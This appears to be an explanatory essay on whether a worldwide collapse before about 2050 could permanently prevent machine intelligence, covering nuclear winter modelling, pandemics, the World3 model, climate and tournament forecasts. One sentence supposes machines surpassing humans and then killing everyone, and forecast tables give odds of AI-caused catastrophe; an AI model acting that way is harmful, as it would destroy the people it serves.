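# Will civilisation survive the next 25 years, and could a collapse prevent machine intelligence?

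## The question and the argument behind it

Industrial civilisation depends on power grids, long supply chains, working governments and a stock of technical knowledge too large for any one group to hold. Researchers who study large-scale risk ask whether a war, a disease or an environmental failure could bring these down worldwide, and what survivors could do afterwards. Several companies are trying to build machines as capable as people at intellectual work, and a collapse before they succeeded would end the attempt. If the survivors never regained an industrial economy, nobody would build such machines later either.

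The argument has three parts. A worldwide collapse may come within the window, the roughly 25 years from late 2026 to about 2050. It may come before the transition to machine intelligence, which is the arrival of machines that match or exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work. The survivors may never recover what they lost. If all three happen, humanity permanently loses its chance of the transition, an outcome called foreclosure.

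Foreclosure requires all three conditions: a collapse happens, it comes before the transition to machine intelligence, and people never rebuild. A collapse in 2045, five years after the transition, might be horrific, but it would be too late to prevent machine intelligence. A collapse that comes before the transition and lasts four centuries only delays it, provided people then rebuild. If no collapse happens, the odds of rebuilding after one don't matter.

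The worry goes back to the early nuclear age. The Spectator's *Men, Food, and the Future* (1954), a review of two books on population and food, called extinction "a widespread preoccupation" and treated the hydrogen bomb as only one possible cause. One of the books was *The Challenge of Man's Future*, in which the American geochemist Harrison Brown (1954) asked how long population and living standards could keep rising. He doubted that a machine civilisation stopped by a catastrophe could restart with the resources left. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle extended the point to any species on any planet in his 1964 book *Of Men and Galaxies*. He argued that reaching high technology is "a one-shot affair" because the coal, oil and rich ores would be gone by a second attempt (quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) included the idea in a general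 theory of risk in *Existential Risks*. He used the word "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but can never develop beyond its present limits, and named a collapse without easy resources as one possible cause. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity" brought on by greater-than-human intelligence, and his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) considered futures in which it never arrives. Vinge asked whether full recovery from a major catastrophe is possible, and said he would like more and better references on the subject.

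### What counts as a collapse

A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. The definition is based only on deaths. Some studies use other thresholds, and the probability of crossing one threshold is a poor guide to the probability of crossing another.

A collapse is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of the industry, institutions and knowledge that sustain present civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it in nearly the same terms. The paper is about disasters caused by AI, but its definition applies whatever the cause. It gives no numerical threshold, so anyone who wants to measure a collapse has to name the functions that matter, measure how much of them was lost, and say how much restoration would be enough. Leaving these choices open is reasonable,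 but it means that two forecasters who disagree about the chance of collapse may have different events in mind.

Mass death does not always cause collapse. The Black Death killed roughly a third of Europe's people and perhaps a tenth of the world's, which puts it close to the threshold for a global catastrophe, yet medieval Europe kept its towns, church, farming and crafts. When Vinge plotted human technology against population, the plague made "barely a nick" in the line. Conversely, institutions could in theory decay far enough over thirty years to count as a collapse without a tenth of humanity dying in any five-year period.

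An unrecoverable collapse is one after which survivors never regain industrial technology. The chance that they do regain it is the recovery probability, *r*. Many collapses, perhaps nearly all, would be recoverable, and the fall of the western Roman Empire is a familiar example. The empire lost its central government and much of its infrastructure and technical skill, but Britain had steam engines about thirteen centuries after Roman rule ended there. Rome's fall was regional, though, and other civilisations carried on, so it is a limited guide to a worldwide collapse, which nobody has ever observed.

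Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Essential capacities could stay depressed for generations or centuries while recovery remained possible. So neither a failure to rebuild by some date nor a low estimate of the survivors' chances proves that they will never recover. A claim that the collapse is permanent needs a reason why recovery would remain impossible. To recover, survivors need only restore enough capacity for a viable future, not recreate today's institutions or machines.

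Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, asks the same of anyone who predicts a permanent collapse. He writes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so a plausible scenario has to explain why they would not. His examples include the permanent destruction of a resource that recovery requires, an irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, and a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase. He seems right to put the burden of explanation there. But his argument does not yield a value for *r*, because the expectation of rebuilding is itself a judgement about something that has never happened to an industrial society.

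Extinction is the death of all humans, though forecasting exercises sometimes use a looser definition. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. It collected estimates of long-range risks from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). Bostrom defines "humanity" more broadly, as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a species descended from ours could carry it on. Extinction before the transition is the extreme case of foreclosure, with *r* equal to zero. A new intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable, but Bostrom considers that very far from certain.

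### Existential catastrophe, and the trouble with "potential"

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. In his earlier paper, Bostrom distinguished these terminal disasters from endurable ones, and he counted even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passes. His later, more exact classification includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Permanent stagnation includes collapse without recovery, a plateau somewhat above the present level, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.

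An unrecoverable collapse is therefore an existential catastrophe by definition, even if a hundred million people go on farming contentedly for a million years. However, machines that surpassed humans and then killed everyone would cause an existential catastrophe without foreclosure, because the transition would already have happened. Foreclosure could also occur without an unrecoverable collapse, since survivors might regain steam and steel, and so count as recovered, but never develop advanced computers. The three-claim argument omits this last possibility and to that extent understates the risk.

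Philosophers dispute the definition. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that no fact settles what "potential" means. A person who measures progress by happiness will see the loss of potential differently from one who measures it by economic output. The objection is strong against the 2002 wording but weaker against permanent stagnation, which Bostrom describes as a purely descriptive category, because whether a society reaches a given level of technology does not depend on anyone's values. He also says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, so whether foreclosure would happen and whether it would be a loss are separate questions.

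Another difficulty is whether to define an existential catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises this question in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and also asks whether a definition based on prospects should measure the loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose a collapse leaves survivors with a 5% chance of rebuilding, and they rebuild. If the definition uses expected value, an existential catastrophe could have occurred on the day of the collapse, because most of the future's expected value was lost then. If it uses outcomes, none occurred. Foreclosure is defined by outcome, so it occurs only if humanity never gets another chance at the transition, even a poor one.

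### From a yearly risk to a 25-year risk

Estimates of catastrophe come with different time spans attached, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call it *h*. Civilisation gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*. It gets through two with probability (1 − *h*)², because it has to survive the first year and then the second. Carry this on for 25 years and subtract from one, and the chance that the event happens at some point in the window is

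$$1-(1-h)^{25}$$

| Hazard rate per year | Chance over 25 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3% | 53% | 95% |

Multiplying the yearly rate by 25 gives a good approximation only for small risks. At 3% a year it gives 75%, which is too high because it keeps adding risk in years when the event has already happened. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used the rate in the top row. It assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year when it worked out how much weight to give future generations, and Bostrom points out that this amounts to 9.5% over a century.

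A total risk can also be converted into an annual one. A 10% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.14% a year, or roughly 3.5% over 25 years. This assumes that the annual risk is constant, and there is no particular reason why the risk of nuclear war, say, should stay constant for decades. When the annual risk changes, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival. For example, a risk of 2% a year for five years followed by 0.5% a year for twenty gives a total risk of about 18%. The total is the same if the twenty lower-risk years come first.

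The timing of the dangerous years matters a great deal when the question is whether collapse or machine intelligence will come first. In the world where the dangerous years come early, the chance of a collapse in the first five years is nearly 10%, compared with about 2.5% in the other world. If machine intelligence arrived after five years, a collapse beforehand would be about four times as likely in the first world, even though both worlds have the same 25-year risk. The argument therefore needs two hazard rates, *c* for collapse and *a* for the transition, and some idea of how each changes over time.

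### Putting the claims together

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing counted only among the cases in which another thing is true. The chance of foreclosure by way of collapse is a chain of them. Write C for a collapse within the window, F for that collapse coming first, before the transition, and N for survivors never recovering:

$$P(\text{foreclosure}) = P(C)\times P(F\mid C)\times P(N\mid C, F)$$

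The last factor is 1 − *r*, where *r* is taken only for collapses that come before the transition. To use invented numbers, a hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 22% chance of collapse; if half of such collapses came before the transition and a fifth of those were permanent, the chance of foreclosure would be about 2.2%. Even if each factor were 50%, the chance would be 12.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki use a shorter chain, multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it ends in a permanent loss, and they note that the two do not need to be independent. But each factor then has to be exactly the right probability, and it is easy to substitute a closely related one by mistake.

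The middle factor is the chance that a collapse, if one came, would come before the transition. This differs from the chance that no transition happens within the window. Suppose the transition were sure to arrive ten years in unless something stopped it, and that a collapse, if one came, were equally likely in any of the 25 years. If no collapse came, the chance of reaching the end of the window without a transition would be zero. But if a collapse did come, it would come first in ten cases out of 25, or 40%.

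It is also easy to confuse the chance of avoiding permanent loss with the chance of recovering from a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki define the first as the chance of avoiding permanent loss given that a hazardous process is under way. They warn that this differs from the chance of recovery once a collapse has already occurred. If one such process in ten ended in collapse, and half of those collapses were permanent, 95% of the processes would end without permanent loss, but only 50% of the collapses would be followed by recovery.

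Even a correct average for *r* over all collapses may be the wrong number here, because the chain only covers collapses that happen before the transition. Suppose nine collapses in ten are mild, with a 2% chance of being permanent, and one in ten is severe, with a 50% chance. The average is then 6.8%. But if severe collapses required weapons that only machine intelligence could design, every collapse before the transition would be mild, and the correct value of *r* would be 2%.

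## How civilisation could collapse within a few decades

A disaster becomes a collapse only if the damage spreads from where it starts to food, power and government across most of the world. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic might cause a collapse in months or a few years. Resource depletion, political decay and climate change would take decades, if they could cause one at all. Each route has several steps, and something could halt the process at most of them.

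### Nuclear war and famine

The explosions in a nuclear war would mainly kill people in the countries at war, but the fires could endanger everyone else. If soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, no rain washes it out and it can stay there for years. It spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. The ground cools, harvests fail, and people starve in countries that no bomb has hit. Scientists named this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s. A huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid could dim the sun in a similar way, though such events are very rare.

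Much of the later work builds on figures from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight in crop and fishery models, and worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The table gives soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and each weapon's explosive yield in kilotons (kt). The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kt.

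| War | Weapons on cities | Soot | Deaths from the blasts | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
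| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kt | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues used the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion, so the last column runs from about 4% to about 80% of humanity. Famine alone passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe in every war but the smallest. In the 150 Tg case, farmland is nearly 15 °C colder at its coldest, and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The whole world was about 5 °C colder in the last ice age. Even the 7% fall in the 5 Tg case would exceed any drop in world harvests since records began in 1961.

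These figures assume that all food trade between countries stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 calories a day and the rest get nothing, so they are not predictions of deaths. Even with normal harvests and no war, a halt in trade would leave about 5% of people unfed. That exceeds the smallest war's toll of 255 million, which is therefore probably due more to lost trade than to the cold.

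The chain of events could stop at the war itself if the war stayed small or spared the cities. In the worst case in the table, all 4,400 weapons hit urban targets. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, has 2,000 warheads. The review committee thought a country at war was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and asked future modellers to include a realistic share of targets outside cities.

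The most disputed step is whether the soot would rise high enough. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, the same as the smallest war in the table. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. When they placed 5 Tg of soot directly in the upper air, their climate model gave about the same cooling as earlier studies. When they also simulated the fires, the fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it, and none of the runs ended in a nuclear winter.

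The two camps therefore roughly agree on what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the rival studies, also attributes the disagreement to how much soot there is to start with and what kind of fire follows a bomb on a dense city. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) tested this by varying the fuel. When the fires burned 1 gram of material per square centimetre of ground, the soot soon left the air and the global climate did not change. When they burned 16 grams, and a hundred such fires burned at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

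So a lot depends on how much of a modern city would burn, and nobody has good data on that. The National Academies found that researchers know far less about the burnable material in towns and industrial areas than in open country, and warned that past city fires may be a poor guide to modern ones.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists tend to find severe cooling and weapons-laboratory scientists tend not to. He suspects institutional interests, because a nuclear first strike makes little sense if the resulting winter would starve the attacker too. His suspicion is a good reason for independent checks, but it doesn't settle who is right. Wagman and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, did find cooling when there was enough fuel. Real fires also give the university side some support. Smoke from forest fires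 in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 warmed in the sun, rose into the stratosphere and stayed for months. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table. Reisner told Eos, an earth-science magazine, that the question is unresolved. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027.

These rival simulations all concern a hundred small bombs, but a war between the United States and Russia would start many more fires. If only a tenth of the 150 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, the result would still be close to the 16 Tg case, with around 900 million people short of food. The largest war would be harmless to countries outside it only if far less than a tenth of the soot reached the stratosphere, and the sceptics have not simulated fires that large.

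The size of the famine in a full 150 Tg winter would depend partly on how people responded. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated what share of humanity's minimum food needs the world could meet in the worst month of such a winter. With no trade and no adaptation, the share was 15%. Wasting less food and diverting animal feed and biofuel crops to people raised it to 29%. Rationing stored food brought it to 37%, and feeding people before animals brought it to 51%.

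The remaining gains came from foods that need little warmth or sunlight. Rivers and colleagues considered seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area nearly the size of Mexico. With all of these, the world could meet 68% of its needs without trade and 109% with it.

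That last figure is a ceiling, because it leaves out the blasts, continued fighting, hoarding, failed banks and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seed. Rivers and colleagues show that feeding everyone is physically possible, but not that frightened governments would manage it. Trade is the weakest part of the plan. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the 37 Tg war by cutting each country's exports in proportion to its lost harvest. In the model, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports, mainly because the cold hits the big exporters hard. The model leaves out export bans and price spikes, which would make matters worse, and new trade routes, which would help.

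A famine on this scale would be a global catastrophe, but whether it also became a collapse would depend on the places that survived it. In the simulations of Xia and colleagues, Australia can still feed itself after the largest war because its wheat crop holds up, and New Zealand suffers less than most. Both countries have power stations, universities and millions of educated people, but they import most of their fuel and nearly all of their advanced machinery, and they would probably face large numbers of refugees. They might or might not keep something like the industry of the mid-twentieth century. No model covers whether they could, and the Academies' committee found human behaviour to be among the most uncertain areas.

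### Pandemics and essential workers

A pandemic does not physically damage infrastructure, so it could bring down civilisation only if too many of the people who run the power stations, drive the lorries and treat the water stopped working.

Past pandemics did not come close to ending global civilisation. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and industrial society continued. To do worse, a disease would have to spread almost everywhere and kill a large share of those it infected, and natural diseases rarely do both. Epidemics after European contact may have killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but those people had no previous exposure to a whole set of new diseases. Laboratory-made pathogens are a greater worry because someone could design one to be both highly contagious and deadly. Making such a pathogen now takes less skill and money than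 it used to, and capable AI may reduce both further.

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic might cause collapse. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease spreads and kills so quickly that essential workers die or refuse to come to work. In a "stealth" pandemic, the infection causes no symptoms for a long time and reaches most of humanity before anyone notices.

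In a severe epidemic, absence from work matters more than death, at least at first. For every worker who dies, several more may stay at home because they are ill, looking after relatives or afraid. Average absence rates can understate the problem because some essential teams are small. A power plant with 40 trained operators that needs 16 to run safely can lose 60% of them, but a specialist repair team of four may be unable to work without two of its members. If enough of these small teams stop working, faults in the power grid go unrepaired and blackouts last longer. Water pumps and treatment works need electricity and regular deliveries of chemicals. Refrigeration and fuel pumps also stop without power, so food spoils or never leaves the warehouse. Each failure gives more people a reason to stay at home, which could cause further failures.

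Jehn and colleagues studied what they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. They list extreme pandemics among its possible causes, together with solar storms, cyberattacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere. In their scenario, factories stop making fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and farmers use up the remaining stocks. Wheat yields in a typical country then fall about as far as they do after the 37 Tg war. Yield losses vary less between countries than after the war, though, and most countries lose between a quarter and half of their food imports, which is less than the war causes them to lose.

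But the modelling assumes the infrastructure has already failed. Nobody seems to have studied how a pandemic could lead to worldwide grid failure nearly as carefully as climate scientists have studied soot, so this part of the argument rests on judgement.

There are several reasons to think it would usually break. Managers can isolate the few people they cannot do without, as the operator of New York State's grid did in 2020, when several dozen staff lived at its control centres for weeks. Demand for power falls when offices and factories close. In rich countries, most people do work that could stop for a year without anyone starving, so there would be many people to retrain. Gopal and colleagues want governments to stockpile high-quality protective equipment for essential workers, which would cost little compared with the loss it would prevent. Fast-spreading diseases also tend to come in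 waves that pass within months, and the machines, soil and sunlight would remain. A stealth pandemic would defeat some of these defences, because the essential workers would be infected before anyone thought of isolating them.

The Black Death is an uncertain guide to what a pandemic would do today. Medieval villagers could grow food without electricity or diesel, so the survivors could still get what they needed after a third of their neighbours died. Modern people depend on many more strangers, but they also know what causes disease and can talk to each other without meeting.

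Mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, are a possible pathogen that would not die out on its own. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards making them. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them, so they could spread through people, animals and crops. The biologists thought that making them was at least a decade away. Because it would take a large, deliberate effort, an agreement not to try could work.

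### Resource limits and the World3 model

The best-known argument for a slow collapse is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built a computer model of the world economy called World3. It tracks a few stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down: population, industrial capital (machines and factories), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Feedbacks connect the stocks. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build new factories, so industry grows faster the larger it gets. Growth also uses up resources and adds pollution, which eventually act against further growth.

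The central mechanism is simple enough to write down. Let *K* be industrial capital, *f* the share of it that extraction takes up, *v* the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, *i* the share of output reinvested in industry, and *L* the average life of a machine in years. Yearly output *Y* and the yearly change in capital are then

$$Y=\frac{K(1-f)}{v},\qquad \Delta K=iY-\frac{K}{L}$$

In the original model *v* is 3 and *L* is 14. If *i* is 30%, capital grows by about 2.4% a year while resources are plentiful and *f* is only 5%. As miners and drillers turn to poorer deposits, *f* rises, and once it passes about 29%, new machines no longer make up for the ones wearing out. The model keeps *f* at 5% until 60% of the resources are left, then raises it to 50% by the time 30% are left, so a long rise ends in a fairly sudden fall. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, health services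 shrink, and death rates go up. Population keeps growing for a while after industry has peaked, which makes the later fall steeper.

In the 1972 book's standard run, collapse happens this century. Doubling the initial resources delays it, but pollution then causes the collapse instead of scarcity. Some other runs add rapid technical progress. Others assume that people choose to limit family size and industrial output, and these avoid collapse.

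Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four such scenarios with real data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other measures. The closest fits were the run with doubled resources and the run with rapid technical progress. In both, growth in industry, food and welfare stops within about a decade of her study. The doubled-resources run then ends in collapse, and the technology run in a milder decline. The standard run, which fitted best in Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, was no longer among the two closest.

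This is weaker support for collapse than it may look. The scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, and Herrington noted that the differences between them were often still small. Until then they all describe a growing world, as actually happened, so a good fit over that period is little evidence of whether, or how fast, a decline will follow.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data as closely as possible and then ran it forward. The model still showed overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before. So the collapse does not come from the particular numbers chosen in the 1970s, though it may still come from the model's structure, which the recalibration did not change.

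That structure leaves out most of what people usually mean by a collapse. World3 treats the whole world as one average place, so it has no countries, trade or wars, and no gap between rich and poor. It has no prices, although rising prices normally lead people to save a scarce material or find a substitute. It puts all non-renewable resources into a single stock, so copper cannot run short while coal remains plentiful. Critics at the University of Sussex showed in *Models of Doom* (1973) that steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Defenders rightly answer that such improvements cannot go on for ever, but the question here is about the next 25 years. World3 gives a good reason to take overshoot seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting when overshoot would happen. It also leaves out knowledge and institutions, so a decline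 in the model might represent a long depression as easily as a collapse.

### Inequality and brittle states

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that societies in which a few people dominate the rest and live off their labour tend to undermine themselves from within. He calls these societies "Goliaths", and his book covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over five thousand years. In his account, the rich take a growing share of the wealth, and ordinary people become poorer and have less reason to defend the state. Members of the elite fight each other for the top positions, corruption spreads, and rulers exploit the land and their subjects harder for smaller returns. The society then collapses when it faces a drought, plague or invasion that a healthier one would have survived.

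These collapses were regional, and most people usually lived through them. Kemp himself stresses this. He points out that people were often better off once their rulers had gone, and that skeletons from after the fall of Rome suggest taller, healthier people than before. History gives little reason to fear a collapse if it mainly means that peasants stop paying taxes.

He answers that the next collapse would be different. The world's states now form a single connected system, so there may be no unaffected region from which to recover. Rulers fighting to keep power now have nuclear weapons rather than swords. Few people could go back to farming if the shops closed, and the climate is changing faster and over a wider area than in the episodes that troubled earlier states.

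These differences seem real, but the claim that state failure would now be catastrophic rests on modern weapons and modern dependence, not on the ancient cases, which are evidence about how states fail. Those cases also don't clearly show that inequality was to blame. Nearly all large early states were unequal, so their collapse tells us little unless a good number of more equal states lasted longer. Archaeologists also often have to judge inequality from house sizes and grave goods. Nor does the theory predict when an unequal state will fall. Rome was extremely unequal for centuries before it fell in the west. The theory's most useful claim here may be that an unequal and distrustful country would cope worse with a pandemic or a famine, and might be more likely to start a war.

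### Climate change

Climate has probably contributed to collapses before. Researchers have linked long droughts to the end of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia about 4,200 years ago and to the abandonment of many Maya cities between the seventh and ninth centuries. Other causes also contributed in each case, and other societies continued.

The physical outlook to 2050 is fairly clear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projects average warming in 2041–2060 of about 2.0 °C above pre-industrial levels if emissions stay moderate, and 2.4 °C if they are very high. Warming of this size would cause worse heatwaves, floods, droughts and crop losses, and many deaths. No mainstream research suggests that it would end industrial society worldwide, and climate scientists have publicly rejected claims that civilisation will probably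 end by 2050.

Some of the more alarming claims are mistakes. In 2019 The Guardian quoted the climate scientist Johan Rockström as doubting that a world 4 °C warmer could support even a billion people. The newspaper later corrected the quote to say that he doubted it could support eight billion, or perhaps half that. The IPCC's scenarios have 8.5 to 11 billion people alive in 2050, but these numbers are modellers' starting assumptions and leave out deaths from climate change, so they are not evidence that a collapse won't happen.

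Climate is most likely to do sudden harm through food. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that, at some point this century, bad harvests in several major farming regions in the same year will more likely than not cut world food supply by at least 10%. That is a bigger fall for a single year than the 7% in the smallest nuclear war scenario. But the war would keep harvests low for five years, while after one bad year farmers can plant again and countries can draw on stored grain. Such a shock could cause hunger and topple governments in countries that import much of their food. It would have to repeat, or set off a war, to threaten civilisation as a whole.

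Kemp and other researchers argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". They have a point, because a lack of studies does not show that we are safe. One such case is a shutdown of the Atlantic current that carries heat towards northern Europe. In 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote that, according to recent studies, earlier work had greatly underestimated this risk, and that a shutdown could happen within decades, though others disagree. It would devastate the Nordic countries and disrupt farming well beyond them. Another case is the breakup of low clouds, which added 8 °C of warming in one model. That would require carbon dioxide levels well above 1,000 parts per million. The level today is about 430 and would be near 500 in 2050 at the present rate of increase.

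Evidence indicates that climate change is a serious strain that could make war, famine and state failure more likely. There is little evidence that it would directly cause worldwide collapse before 2050, but the risk is much more uncertain at higher temperatures and over longer periods.

### How fast each route could act

A nuclear war could start in any year and do most of its damage well within the next 25 years. The exchange might last a week, the resulting cold would peak within two years, and most of the starvation would follow soon after. A severe pandemic could cause services to fail within a year or two of the first cases. Neither requires new science, except a pandemic of mirror bacteria, which seem unlikely to be created before the mid-2030s.

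World3 falls somewhere in between. In its best-fitting runs, decline begins in the 2020s or 2030s but takes decades, so by 2050 it might look more like a long slump than a collapse. Political decay of the kind Kemp describes could take ten years or three hundred. The most dangerous levels of warming would mostly come after 2050, and falling birth rates, which some people also count as a threat to civilisation, would take generations to have their effect.

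A war or a pandemic could strike next year, before even a very early transition to machine intelligence. Most of the risk from the slow routes falls in the 2040s and later, so they would mostly come too late to prevent a transition in the 2030s. Before then, their effect would be mainly indirect, through a war that a food crisis helped to start or an epidemic that a weakened state failed to contain.

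## What forecasters say about the years to 2050

Researchers can use climate and crop models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war, but not how likely the war is. There is no formula for that probability, so they ask people to estimate it. Answers for the period to about 2050 range from roughly 1% to 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions people were answering, and the rest from real disagreement.

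### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is probably the most careful attempt to cover every cause at once. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the institute's post on the nuclear results. Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers in her post on the AI results, which must be a slip, because her own tables include answers from 88 superforecasters. Some of the experts specialised in one danger, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general.

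Participants first wrote down their own forecasts, then discussed them online with people of their own type, and later with people of the other type. They answered 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, so for distant dates they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

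The broadest question was about a global catastrophe from any cause. The median superforecaster gave it a 0.85% chance by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. These equal hazard rates of about 0.10% a year until 2030, 0.15% from then to 2050, and 0.11% afterwards. So the superforecasters thought the 2030s and 2040s would be the most dangerous decades of the century, though not by much. About four of the forecast years have now passed without a catastrophe, which leaves about 3.4% for late 2026 to 2050.

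The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median forecasts as a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. If the experts' risk builds up over the century in the same pattern as the superforecasters' does, the experts' chance of catastrophe by 2050 is about 9%. The 2050 figure is an inference, and nobody in the tournament gave it as a forecast.

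The two groups disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear weapons. In the table, "specialists" refers to about 30 AI experts in the AI rows and 13 nuclear experts in the nuclear rows.

| Cause and date | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
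| Nuclear weapons, by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Nuclear weapons, by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe not caused by humans at only 0.015% by 2050. Some of the Institute's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left pandemics out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey afterwards, for 2100 only. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by then and natural ones 1%. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the biology experts gave natural pathogens 0.85%. This was the only biological risk on which the experts were less worried than the superforecasters.

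The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2050 from AI, nuclear weapons and non-human causes add up to about 0.04%. Adding their figure for pathogens over the whole century brings the sum to just over 0.05%. But their median for the total risk of extinction by 2050 was 0.3%, more than five times as high.

This is not necessarily a mistake, because medians don't have to add up. Suppose three people each see a 1% risk, but one fears only AI, another only war and the third only disease. The median for each cause is then zero, while the median for the total is 1%. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who feared one danger tended to fear the others too, which should bring the medians closer to adding up. Some participants may have been thinking of causes that nobody asked about. Others may have found it hard to tell 0.03% from 0.3%.

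The Institute's survey of the public gives a reason to suspect the latter. People who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's staff, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities, and among experts, most of whom already had settled views. He is probably right, but an effect that large could shrink a great deal and still matter. The catastrophe figures are less exposed to it because they are not so close to zero.

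### Nuclear war by 2045

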